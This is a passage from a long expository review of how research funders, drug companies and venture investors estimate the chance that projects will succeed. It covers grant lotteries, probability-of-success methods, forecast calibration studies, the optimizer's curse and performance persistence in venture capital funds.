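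A lottery loses more citations when it covers a wider range of scores. Suppose an agency can fund half of the applications in the top 20%. Choosing by score gives an average percentile of about 5, and drawing lots gives about 10. By the same arithmetic as before, the grants chosen by lottery would receive about 10% fewer citations. If the agency instead funded everything better than the 8th percentile and drew lots only between the 8th and the 12th, the grants in the draw would receive about 2% fewer citations, and the other grants would be unaffected.

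A lottery mainly saves the time panels spend on discussion and final scoring, because reviewers still have to read every application to find the top fifth. A funder could avoid most of the work only by replacing review with a basic check.

New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery to award its Explorer Grants. According to Ginther and Heggeness, the council screens short proposals for eligibility and then funds them at random, at about $100,000 each, until the money runs out. The grants take up about 2% of the council's budget. A 2020 survey found that scientists who won them supported the lottery, as winners might be expected to, but it didn't examine what their research produced.

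Ginther and Heggeness propose a randomized trial in which an agency would review applications as usual and then randomly divide its panels into three groups. In the first, staff could choose freely among the applications. In the second, they would have to follow written rules and record every departure from them. In the third, a lottery would choose among the applications with the best scores. Later publications and grants would show which method worked best. Ginther and Heggeness describe New Zealand as already running this kind of experiment, but its Explorer scheme uses only a lottery, with no comparison group.

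A lottery could also improve the evidence on peer review. Scores can't influence which proposals in the draw get funded, so range restriction and selective exceptions by staff would no longer distort the relationship between scores and results among those proposals. The Explorer Grants would suit such a study especially well because every eligible proposal enters the draw. If reviewers scored the proposals beforehand and the council kept those scores sealed, it could run most of the test that Lindner and Nakamura asked for with some extra reviewing.

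## How drug companies estimate a project's probability of success

Grant panels score proposals without estimating each one's chance of success, but drug companies need that estimate to decide whether a drug's potential sales justify the cost of testing it. The probability of technical success (PTS) is a developer's estimate of the chance that a project will pass one stage of testing, or all the remaining stages, on scientific grounds.

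### From stage probabilities to a drug's value

A drug that looks promising in the laboratory goes through three phases of clinical testing, outlined in *Improving the assessment of the probability of success* (Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2021), a paper written mostly by employees of the drug company Novartis. Phase I trials are small and mainly test whether people tolerate the drug. Phase II trials test for signs that it works and then for the best dose. Phase III trials are large and meant to confirm the benefit. The company then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve the drug.

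A phase transition is a project's move from one stage to the next. Analysts calculate a stage's success rate by dividing the number of projects that advanced by the number that advanced or stopped. A drug has to pass every stage, so its overall chance of success is the product of the stage rates. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives rates for 2014 to 2023 from a database owned by Chancellor's employer, Citeline. The last column shows their product.

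| Stage | Share that passed | Chance of approval for a drug entering this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 14.1% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 50.5% |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 91.8% |

Companies use these probabilities to calculate a project's risk-adjusted value, or expected net present value. Hampson and colleagues define it approximately as the probability of success times the value of the rewards, minus the costs, with future sums discounted to today's money. A more exact version counts the cost of each stage only if the drug gets that far.

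A hypothetical drug is ready for Phase II. Phase II costs $40 million, Phase III costs $200 million, and an approved drug is worth $600 million. The team estimates the chances of passing Phase II, Phase III and regulatory review at 40%, 60% and 90%. If the drug passes Phase II, the project will be worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 600 − 200 = $124 million. Today it is worth 0.4 × 124 − 40 = $9.6 million, so the company goes ahead.

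| | Chance of approval | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| The team's estimates | 21.6% | $9.6 million |
| Phase II chance is really 30% | 16.2% | −$2.8 million |
| Phase III chance is really 50% | 18.0% | −$12.0 million |

An error of ten percentage points at either stage makes a losing project look profitable. The error in Phase III costs more, even though it changes the chance of approval less, because the extra failures come after the company has spent the $200 million.

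### Why published success rates differ

Most estimates start from a base rate, but published base rates vary widely. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) found that 13.8% of projects entering Phase I between 2000 and 2015 led to an approved drug, about twice Chancellor's figure. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of 14.3% for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022.

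Published success rates differ partly because researchers count different things. If a company tests one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one of them, the success rate is 100% per drug but 20% per combination of drug and disease. Chancellor counts combinations, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count drugs and their first approvals. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's lead disease, their rate rose from 13.8% to 21.6%. The averaging method also affects the rate. Schuhmacher and colleagues' 14.3% is the mean of 18 companies' rates, which ran from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. Dividing all 274 approvals by all 2,092 drugs gives 13.1%.

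Missing records make an even bigger difference. A database may show a drug in Phases I and III but no Phase II trial. Wong and colleagues assume that such a drug passed Phase II, and they follow each project along its whole path. The usual method multiplies rates based only on recorded transitions and gives 6.9% for the same data, although the stage rates printed beside that figure multiply to 8.7%. Wong and colleagues argue that the usual method is too pessimistic because it misses approved drugs with incomplete records.

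But filling the gaps can make the rate too high, because researchers can only notice a missing trial if the drug went on to a later phase. Suppose 40 of 100 drugs pass Phase II and a fifth of the trials are missing at random. Of the 80 recorded drugs, 32 passed, which gives the correct rate of 40%. Adding back the eight missing successes, but not the 12 missing failures, gives 40 out of 88, or 45%.

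Wong and colleagues' stage rates also need care in a valuation, because 66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0% multiply to 22.8%, while the overall success rate is 13.8%. Wong and colleagues count a drug still in Phase II as a success in the Phase I rate but leave it out of the overall rate.

Success rates also depend on the disease. In Wong and colleagues' data, 3.4% of cancer projects succeeded, compared with 33.4% of vaccines against infectious diseases. Chancellor thinks the growing share of cancer drugs has pulled down the industry's average.

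Companies' own standards also affect success rates. According to Chancellor, the Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, as companies began to look for early signs of efficacy and stop weak drugs sooner. Success rates in Phases II and III fell too, though stricter early screening should have raised them, so screening can't be the whole explanation.

The decline may have paused. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the year before. Among small companies, 75% of projects that had used AI passed Phase I, a much higher rate than for similar projects that had not. However, the sample was small, and the two groups did about equally well in Phase II.

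Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) report in *Need for NAMs* that published studies have put the failure rate in drug development at about 80% to 91% since the 1960s. Several of these researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, which is more of a concern for their explanation of the failures than for the rates.

### Adjusting a benchmark by judgment

The simplest way to produce a PTS is to adjust the success rate of similar projects. A team might start from 28% for Phase II and raise it to 38% because genetic evidence supports the drug's mechanism. A ten-point difference can decide whether a project goes ahead, as the example of the invented drug showed. This method is quick, but Hampson and colleagues object that such adjustments are open to bias and that different teams will make them inconsistently.

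Analysts can replace some of this judgment with statistical models that estimate a benchmark for each project from its characteristics. Hampson and colleagues warn that these models must use only information available at the time of the decision.

### Averaging over uncertainty about the drug's effect

A company that has some evidence about a drug's effect can calculate the chance that the next trial will detect it. Statisticians usually plan a trial around its power, the chance of a statistically significant result if the drug has a particular assumed effect. Nobody knows the drug's true effect in advance, so power can differ from the probability of success. Stylianou, Blanks and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials*, explain that GSK (formerly GlaxoSmithKline) used to treat power as the probability of success. Its Phase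 III trials nominally had 90% power, but success rates across the industry were lower.

Assurance is the chance of a successful trial averaged over that uncertainty. It requires a prior distribution, which describes how likely the company considers each possible effect before the trial. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation v, and the trial will estimate the effect with standard error s. The result is significant in the drug's favour if the estimate is above 1.96s. The estimate can differ from m because the true effect differs from m and because the trial measures that effect with error. The two variances add up, so

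assurance = Φ((m − 1.96s) ÷ √(s² + v²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

With m = 0.3, v = 0.2 and s = 0.1, assurance is Φ(0.104 ÷ 0.224), or about 68%. A conventional power calculation assumes the true effect is exactly 0.3, which removes v from the formula and gives Φ(1.04), or about 85%.

A larger trial only partly closes this gap. Quadrupling the number of patients halves s to 0.05, which raises power to almost 100% but assurance to only 84%. Even an infinitely large trial would have an assurance of only 93%, because this prior puts a 7% chance on the drug having no benefit or doing harm.

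### How GSK asks its experts

When existing data can't supply a prior, a company can ask experts for one. GSK does this with the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes GSK's experience with more than 30 studies.

The organisers choose the experts, train them to express beliefs as probabilities, and give them a dossier of the evidence. Each expert then describes the drug's likely effect without seeing anyone else's answer. GSK prefers the "roulette" method, in which experts stack chips over the possible values to build a histogram. A facilitator reveals the answers and asks the experts to explain their differences. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, though individual experts don't have to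 share that view. Finally, someone writes a record of the session.

The discussion can also improve the trial. In one session about a rare disease, a physician predicted that some doctors would temporarily reduce their patients' medication so that the patients would have enough flare-ups to qualify. Another expected doctors to follow the rules as intended. GSK calculated assurance separately for each view and reworded the entry criteria to reduce the risk of doctors cutting medication.

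Dallow and colleagues found that experts tended to describe the effect they hoped for, especially when there was little data. Many were members of the project team or physicians who wanted a new treatment for their patients. GSK therefore tries to include some independent experts and shows all of the experts the success rates of similar drugs.

A single bell curve can also understate the chance that a drug does nothing. GSK addresses this with a "spike and smear" prior, which puts some probability on exactly zero effect and spreads the rest over the possible benefits. Suppose experts put the chance of no effect at 40% and otherwise hold the normal prior from the example above. A drug with no effect still has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour, so the assurance is 0.4 × 0.025 + 0.6 × 0.68, or about 42%.

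Stylianou and colleagues used this kind of prior for a proposed trial in Kenya of sunflower seed oil as a skin treatment for very small newborns. Their panel estimated a 66% chance of some benefit and expected any benefit to be a reduction in deaths of between 1% and 50%. The statisticians treated all values in that range as equally likely and simulated a million trials. In 47% of them, deaths fell by a statistically significant 15% or more.

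Simple arithmetic gives almost the same answer. About 71% of the range from 1% to 50% lies above 15%, and 0.66 × 0.71 is 0.47. The million simulations therefore added little to what the experts had said, and the 47% is only as reliable as their judgment.

Expert priors can also differ greatly from those a statistical model produces. For a combination drug for rhinitis, the prior that six GSK experts agreed on gave an assurance of about 55%, while a model based on earlier trials gave about 80%. The team decided to stagger its two Phase III trials instead of running them together, so that it would risk less money at once. Dallow and colleagues call the model's figure over-optimistic, which assumes the experts were right.

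### How Novartis combines trial data with benchmarks

Hampson and colleagues designed a Bayesian method for Novartis to use at the end of Phase II. It starts with a prior based on the success rate of similar projects, then updates it with data from the drug's own Phase II trials.

Companies need the prior because they mostly start Phase III after good Phase II results, and some of those results are good by luck, another case of the optimizer's curse. The prior pulls a surprisingly large estimated effect back towards what is typical for such drugs, most strongly when the Phase II trials were small.

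The statisticians then draw many possible true effects from the updated distribution and simulate the planned Phase III trials for each one. They count how often every trial has a statistically significant result and the average effect is large enough. Novartis counts a project as successful only if regulators approve the drug and its benefits are large enough for health systems and insurers to pay for it.

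Phase II trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so Novartis uses industry data to estimate the risk of a serious safety problem. Outside cancer, about 15% of Phase III failures are due to safety. If a drug has a 60% benchmark chance of passing Phase III, its chance of avoiding a safety failure is 1 − 0.40 × 0.15, or 94%. Novartis multiplies the simulated success rate by this figure and then adjusts for regulatory and other remaining risks.

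### The asthma workshop

This calculation needs Phase II trials that measured the same thing as the planned Phase III trials. The Phase II trials of fevipiprant, an asthma drug, had not done this. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021) describes how Novartis held a SHELF workshop in July 2019 to get experts' judgements instead. The Phase III trials were almost complete, but the experts didn't know the results.

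The main Phase III outcome was the rate of moderate to severe asthma attacks. No Phase II trial had measured fevipiprant's effect on these, but one had found that it reduced eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients' sputum. Five Novartis experts, two from the fevipiprant team, met for four hours. Their dossier included 22 trials of other treatments' effects on both eosinophils and attacks.

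The facilitator asked how much the drug would reduce attacks if it lowered eosinophils by 65%, near the middle of the range that the Phase II data suggested. The experts agreed that an impartial observer would see a 30% chance of a reduction below 25%, a 50% chance of one below 35%, and a 30% chance of one above 40%. They then gave median estimates of the reduction in attacks for larger and smaller falls in eosinophils. The statisticians weighted these answers by how likely each fall was to produce a prior for the drug's effect on attacks.

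The experts also estimated the drug's effect on lung function, measured as the volume of air a patient can breathe out in one second. Because a drug that prevents attacks probably improves breathing too, the facilitator asked for the chance that both effects would fall on the same side of their medians. The group settled on 70%; an answer of 50% would have meant the effects were unrelated.

Novartis wanted at least 40% fewer attacks and a 120 ml improvement in lung function, and the calculated probability of achieving both was 4%. With a target of 30% fewer attacks and no requirement for lung function, the probability was 41%. The experts' beliefs about the drug were the same in both calculations, so a probability of success means little without knowing how success was defined.

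The trials failed. No comparison with placebo showed a statistically significant reduction in attacks after adjustment for multiple tests, and the results almost ruled out both of Novartis's targets. The company did not apply for approval in asthma. The experts had correctly considered the lung-function target almost unreachable, but they had thought the target for attacks was reasonably possible.

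Holzhauer and colleagues think the result supports the use of expert elicitation, but caution against reading too much into one example. The result is weak evidence that the workshop's forecast was accurate. Industry benchmarks for this type of drug put the chance of passing Phase III at 60% and the chance of approval after that at 94%, or 56% overall. A failure has a probability of 96% if the workshop's 4% forecast is right and 44% if the benchmark is right, so it favours the forecast by a factor of only about 2.2. Even that factor overstates the support for the forecast, because the 4% referred to a stricter definition of success.

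The workshop also doesn't show that elicitation would have stopped the project in time. The experts used evidence that was not available when Novartis decided, four years earlier, to start Phase III. Novartis has since run several similar workshops, and comparing all their forecasts with the trial results would be a much better test.

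## How drug-development forecasts compare with what happened

Judging whether a company's probabilities are accurate takes a long record of forecasts and outcomes, not just one failed asthma drug. The US drug company Eli Lilly has kept such a record. *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) describes the company's approach and the evaluation of 26 years of its assessments. But the article's public abstract contains no results. It doesn't give the number of assessments, how often projects with a given probability succeeded, or whether accuracy differed by phase.

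*Toward Superforecasting*, the consultancy SDG's page about a talk by Persinger and Andersen, says that Andersen created Lilly's assessment panel and Persinger now leads it. The people reporting on the panel have therefore also run it. The page rates the panel's results far above those of most business forecasters, again without figures. Lilly's record shows that a drug company can compare its forecasts with outcomes for decades, but the public summaries don't show how accurate the forecasts were.

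Comparable records from other drug companies are scarce. Balthasar (1978), in *Calling the shots in R&D*, used the Swiss company Sandoz as a case study and claimed in the subtitle that subjective probability allows "a reliable estimate of potential success five to ten years ahead". Meadows and Marquis found much less accurate forecasts in the records they analysed, but those came from companies outside the drug industry.

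Companies also choose whether to publish, and those with good results have more reason to do so. If ten companies all forecast a 40% chance of success for projects whose true chance was 30%, and each checked 50 finished projects, their observed success rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The luckiest of the ten would, on average, see a success rate of 40%, matching its forecast. If only that company published its record, drug companies would appear well calibrated.

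### Investigators forecasting their own trials

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials. They asked each investigator to estimate separately the probability that the trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, that it would recruit its full planned number of patients, and that it would finish by the date in its registration. They got answers from 740 investigators and later looked up what had happened in those trials.

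| | Positive main result | Full recruitment | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known outcome | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Share that achieved it | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score of a historical base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events. They ranked trials by their chance of a positive result fairly well, but their Brier score was no better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

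Both results are possible because, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, the Brier score captures discrimination and calibration together. It can be split into three parts:

Brier score = base-rate score − gain from discrimination + loss from miscalibration.

The base-rate score is the 0.246 (0.433 × 0.567) that someone would get by forecasting the actual success rate of 43.3% for every trial. The loss from miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the success rates of trials with similar forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues put it at 0.064. The total is 0.25, so the investigators' ability to discriminate between successes and failures must have improved their score by about 0.06, roughly as much as their poor calibration worsened it.

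Much of the loss would be easy to correct. Subtracting the average error of 16.3 percentage points from every forecast would lower the Brier score by 0.163², or 0.027, to about 0.22. The other 0.037 of the loss came from errors that varied with the probability forecast. More than a third of the forecasts were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, which is more certainty than most investigators could justify. Correcting these errors as well would bring the score to about 0.19 without changing how the forecasts ranked the trials. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because a correction fitted to 104 trials would also fit some of their noise.

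Recalibrating the forecasts of completion dates, by contrast, would not make them useful. Miscalibration added 0.406 to their score, and removing all of it would leave a score of about 0.11, practically the same as forecasting the base rate of 13.4% for every trial. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.55, which means the investigators could barely tell which trials would finish on time, so a funder could ignore their answers and use the base rate.

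However, a trial that finished one day late or recruited 99 of 100 patients counted as a failure, and some investigators may have had a looser standard in mind when they answered. This could explain part of the gap for recruitment and timing, but it doesn't apply to the main result.

The AUC of 0.76 may also be higher than a drug company could expect when comparing its own candidates. The survey covered trials of drugs, devices, food supplements and behavioural programmes, and 40% of the 104 trials tested treatments that regulators had already approved. Trials in some of these categories probably succeed more often than trials in others, and investigators who knew that could have achieved a higher AUC as a result. A company choosing between unapproved drugs at the same stage has fewer such clues. With only 104 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC is also wide, from 0.65 to 0.85.

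Only one investigator in six replied to the survey. Respondents had similar publication records to non-respondents, but they could still have been unusually confident or candid. The first 104 trials to report may also have done better than the rest, because researchers often publish positive results sooner. If so, the investigators' forecasts of positive results were even more over-optimistic than they appear.

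### Oncologists forecasting other people's trials

Specialists who aren't running a trial have less reason to be optimistic about it. In one test, 137 oncologists each forecast the main results of five ongoing randomized trials in their own specialty. On average they gave the trials a 34% chance of a positive result, which was slightly too pessimistic, since 40% were positive. They had the overall success rate about right but did almost no better than guessing at which trials would succeed (AUC 0.52), roughly the reverse of the investigators' performance.

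The experts' average Brier score was 0.29, worse than if they had forecast 50% for every trial. Forecasting 34% for every trial would have scored 0.24. The difference comes from variation among the individual forecasts. If the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points would be enough to raise the score from 0.24 to 0.29. An expert who can't distinguish between projects would score better by giving them all the same probability.

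Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, got better forecasts from 148 experts on breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. Half of the experts first practised on five completed trials and learned how accurate they had been, but this training made no measurable difference. The AUC was 0.73 for the trained experts and 0.70 for the others, and both groups had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25. Their loss from miscalibration was only 0.01.

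A difference of 0.2 in AUC between the two studies could easily be chance, because both covered few trials. Doussau and colleagues collected 1,217 forecasts, but on only 25 trials, and the earlier test had about 15. If most experts share the same opinion of a trial, one surprising result makes nearly all of them wrong. The AUC can therefore have a standard error of about 0.16 with 15 trials and about 0.12 with 25, however many experts take part. Together, the studies suggest that oncologists have some ability to rank cancer trials, but how much is very uncertain.

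### Cancer researchers forecasting replications

Drug projects often begin with published experiments on animals, so companies need to know which findings to believe. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology had independent laboratories repeat such experiments. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers to forecast the first six replications in mice. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect again, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as the original. Results were available for five of the six replications, and none succeeded by either standard.

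Five studies are enough to reject the 75% forecast. If each replication had a 75% chance of finding a significant effect, and the outcomes were independent, all five would fail only about one time in a thousand. But five studies are too few to establish that the true rate is near zero, because all five would still fail about 5% of the time if each had a 45% chance of success.

This sample can't be used to measure discrimination, because calculating an AUC requires at least one success and one failure, and all five replications failed. With only failures, the Brier score is the average of the squared forecasts, so the most pessimistic researcher gets the best score. Benjamin and colleagues found that researchers with more highly cited work had better scores, and that those who worked on the same topic as the original study had worse ones. In this sample, that means only that the first group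 was more pessimistic and the second more optimistic. If all five replications had succeeded, the same forecasts would have given the topic specialists the better scores.

The researchers were more optimistic about mouse studies close to their own work. For those studies, 63% of their forecasts put the chance of replication at 75% or higher, compared with 51% for other studies. In the medical-school competition that Boudreau and colleagues ran, by contrast, reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own field. The two tasks differ because the mouse studies were already published and the researchers may have relied on similar findings themselves.

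A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The replicating laboratories had trouble obtaining the original materials, and two of the replications were hard to interpret. The researchers may therefore have overestimated the original findings, underestimated how hard the experiments were to repeat, or both. Either problem would matter to a company planning to base a drug programme on a published result, but only the first means that the drug is unlikely to work.

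### Why chosen projects fall short of their estimates

Over-prediction like the investigators' can come from the optimizer's curse as well as from wishful thinking. The curse affects even unbiased estimates once someone uses them to choose projects.

Suppose half of a company's projects have a true 20% chance of success and the other half have a true 40% chance, so the base rate is 30%. The team's estimate for each project is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low, so the estimates are right on average.

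| Team's estimate | Share of projects | Actual success rate | Estimate after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | one quarter | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | half | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | one quarter | 40% | 40% |

If the company runs only the projects rated at a 50% chance of success, 40% of them will succeed, because their high ratings were partly due to errors in their favor. Projects rated at 10% will succeed more than 10% of the time.

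The correction is to move each estimate towards the base rate:

new estimate = w × old estimate + (1 − w) × base rate.

The weight w is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between projects. In this example, each project's true chance of success is ten points above or below the average, and each estimate is ten points too high or too low, so w is one half. An estimate of 50% is therefore adjusted toward the 30% average to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30%, or 40%, which is the actual success rate of projects with that estimate.

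Shrinking forecasts toward the base rate doesn't change the order of projects that share a base rate and a weight, so for those projects it improves calibration without changing discrimination. It can change the order of projects from different groups. With a weight of one half for both, a cancer drug rated at 50% in a group with a 20% base rate falls to 35%. A vaccine rated at 46% in a group with a 40% base rate falls only to 43%, so it now ranks above the cancer drug.

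A company can't observe a project's true chance of success, so it has to estimate the weight w from past outcomes. In the example, the success rates of projects rated 40 points apart differ by only 20 points, so the correct weight is one half. But the company can make this comparison only if it also ran some of the low-rated projects. If it ran only those rated at 50%, it would learn to lower that rating by ten points, but not how to adjust other ratings.

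The curse also affects estimates of a drug's value. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product Development* (2019) gives an example with three projects, each worth $100 million. The company's valuations are unbiased but have a standard deviation of $75 million. The highest of the three valuations will average $163 million, so a company that picks that project should expect it to be worth $63 million less than its valuation. Because the three projects are worth the same, the company should give the valuations no weight.

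Gary Summers, the consultant who wrote the article, calculates that real differences between drugs account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in value forecasts made just after Phase II. His simulations suggest that companies overvalue the drugs they take into Phase III by 25% to 45%. These figures depend on his model and industry-wide data, so they don't show how far off any particular company's estimates are.

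Summers recommends finding the weight by dividing the variance of drugs' realised profits by the variance of the earlier forecasts. This works if the drugs represent the whole group, but only drugs that reach the market have realised profits. Companies mostly launch drugs with high forecasts, which narrows the range of the forecasts more than the range of the profits. This makes the ratio too high, so the company shrinks its estimates too little. The optimizer's curse also doesn't explain why returns on late-stage development at 12 large companies fell from 10% to 2% over eight years, although Summers implies that it does. The curse predicts a steady shortfall, which would grow only if forecasts became noisier or companies became more selective.

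Selection could explain some of the 16-point gap between the investigators' forecasts and their results, because people tend to run the trials they think most promising. It explains the 59-point gap in completion dates much less well, since few investigators choose a trial because they expect it to finish on time. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this gap to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take.

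### How many outcomes a company needs

A company that suspects its estimates are too high can compare its average forecast, p, with the true success rate, q. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

n = [(1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) ÷ (p − q)]²

finished projects. For Phase II, Chancellor's industry figures put the success rate at 28%. If a company with that success rate forecasts 38%, the formula gives [(0.951 + 0.377) ÷ 0.10]², or about 180 projects. The other rows of the table also use his rates.

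| Forecast covers | True success rate | Company's average forecast | Finished projects needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 57% | about 190 |
| Phase II | 28% | 38% | about 180 |
| Phase III | 55% | 65% | about 180 |
| Phase I to approval | 7% | 17% | about 90 |

The 18 large companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied started clinical tests of 2,092 drugs in 17 years, or about seven per company per year. At that pace, a company would need about 27 years to detect a ten-point bias in its Phase I forecasts, which is about as long as Lilly's whole record. Detecting the same bias in Phase II or Phase III forecasts would take longer because fewer drugs get that far. Detecting a five-point bias takes roughly four times as many projects.

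The formula also assumes that projects succeed or fail independently, but drugs that act on the same biological mechanism often fail together. If projects come in groups of five and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the company needs 1.4 times as many projects, or about 250 for Phase II. Testing one drug against several diseases adds outcomes faster, but each one adds less information because the outcomes are correlated.

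Large errors show up much sooner. Investigators gave trials an average 72% chance of finishing on time. If that had been right, the chance of at most one in five trials finishing on time would have been about 2%. At the actual rate of 13%, it is 86%, so a company could detect an error that large from its first five trials. It can also check forecasts of recruitment and completion dates for almost every trial, including those that fail scientifically, although a team that is realistic about schedules may not be realistic about its drug.

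A company can start correcting smaller errors without waiting decades. After 40 Phase II projects, the observed success rate has a standard error of about seven points. If other companies' forecasting biases typically vary by about seven points around zero, the best estimate of the company's own bias is half the gap it observes. A company that forecast 38% and saw 28% succeed would then lower its next forecasts by five points. This shrinks the correction in the same way as the estimates for individual projects.

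Meadows and Marquis warned against reading too much into small groups of projects. They noted that a coin that lands on the same side in eight of ten tosses may still be fair. The same caution applies when a company divides its forecasts by phase, disease and team and then looks for the group with the worst record.

### Team incentives and commercial decisions

The people who know most about a drug usually work on it, and their jobs or bonuses may depend on its progress. *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects* found that managers' relation to a project influenced the probabilities they gave it. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) compared drug projects with data on managers' pay. It found that when companies began to reward managers for moving projects forward, the managers took more of the companies' own drugs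 into clinical trials, and the added drugs were less promising.

Such rewards can make bad forecasts look accurate. Whether a drug counts as passing Phase II depends partly on whether the company decides to start Phase III, and the forecasters may influence that decision. In an invented example, 28 of 100 drugs deserve to advance, but the team forecasts that 38% will, and the company advances 38. The Phase II forecast then looks perfectly calibrated. If the 28 good drugs each have a 55% chance of passing Phase III and the ten extra drugs each have a 20% chance, the Phase III success rate falls from 55% to 46%. The error appears in Phase III, after the company has paid for ten more large trials.

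Lilly's history suggests that recording probabilities doesn't stop a company from advancing drugs with weak data. According to *What If You Can't Pick Winners in R&D?* (Shaywitz, 2024), Lilly's head of research, Daniel Skovronsky, has said that Lilly and other companies used to advance such drugs because they filled a commercial need. The drugs generally failed in later, more expensive trials, and Skovronsky has tried to end the practice. It isn't clear whether Lilly's panel gave them high probabilities, which would count against the panel, or low ones that managers ignored.

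Shaywitz himself thinks PTS figures provide false precision and little insight. His main examples are drugs that became very successful although their companies had expected little from them, such as the cancer drug pembrolizumab, whose potential Merck did not recognise when it acquired the drug by buying Schering-Plough. These examples are weak evidence against probability estimates, because one in ten drugs with a well-calibrated 10% chance will succeed, and looking only at the successes makes the estimates seem too low. Shaywitz warns against this kind of selection when companies draw lessons from their own successes. His examples also concern forecasts of how much a drug would sell, rather than whether it would work.

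Companies also stop drugs for commercial reasons, and those projects have no technical outcome. Suppose a company estimates that each of 100 drugs has a 40% chance of passing Phase II. It stops 20 of them because the market has changed, and 32 of the remaining 80 pass. The success rate is 40% without the 20 stopped drugs, as forecast, but counting them as failures lowers it to 32% and makes the forecasts look eight percentage points too high.

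Either figure could be wrong, because the true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all 20 drugs would have failed, to 52%, if all would have passed. That range is twice as wide as the ten-point bias the company hopes to detect, and more projects won't narrow it if the company keeps stopping a fifth of them. Leaving out the stopped drugs is fair only if the commercial decisions were unrelated to the drugs' technical prospects. They are often related, because a drug with a modest effect is also harder to sell, and a team may prefer to blame the market for a project that was already in trouble.

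Meadows and Marquis classified projects that ended because of staff shortages or changed market objectives separately from technical failures. A drug company could do the same, and also have the panel record a final probability before management announces that it is stopping a drug for commercial reasons. If these final probabilities were well below the original forecasts, leaving the drugs out of the comparison would make the forecasts look better than they were.

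Decisions to cancel a drug for commercial reasons also depend on sales forecasts, which are poor. Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts* describes a study in which analysts' forecasts a year before launch missed actual peak sales by 71%, and improved only slowly once drugs were on the market. A company that cancels a drug because of such a forecast may be giving up a valuable product, and it will have no trial result or sales figures to show that it made a mistake.

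## Whether successful venture capital firms stay successful

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and hope that a few will become very valuable. Researchers who study these firms can test performance persistence, the tendency of investors who did well before to do well again. They usually can't test calibration, because they have data on returns instead of stated probabilities.

### How a fund works and why repeated success matters

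A venture firm raises money in a series of funds. The partners who manage a fund put in about 1% of the capital, and outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments supply the rest (Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Vissing-Jørgensen, 2008, *Informational Hold-up and Performance Persistence in Venture Capital*). The fund buys stakes in companies and profits mainly when some of them go public or are bought. Once the outside investors have their capital back, the partners take a share of any profit, called the carry. The partners also receive a fee based on the fund's size. A fund lasts about ten years, but firms usually raise the next one after three to five.

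One successful fund is weak evidence of skill, because a single company can account for most of the fund's return. If returns depended only on luck, a firm with one excellent fund would be no more likely than other firms to have a second. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) note in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* that this is nearly true of mutual funds and hedge funds.

Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar reported in 2005 that private equity firms whose previous fund did well tended to do well with their next one. (Private equity includes venture capital and buyout funds, which buy established companies.) They estimated how much a fund's return rises, on average, with the return of the firm's previous fund. Nanda and colleagues give the estimates for venture funds as 0.69 for returns relative to the stock market and 0.57 for annual returns. The second figure means that if one firm's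 fund earned 10 percentage points a year more than another's, its next fund would earn about 5.7 points a year more on average.

Later researchers found flaws in the database behind these figures. The figures also rely on the earlier fund's final return, which investors don't yet know when they have to decide whether to invest in the next one.

### How often top funds repeat

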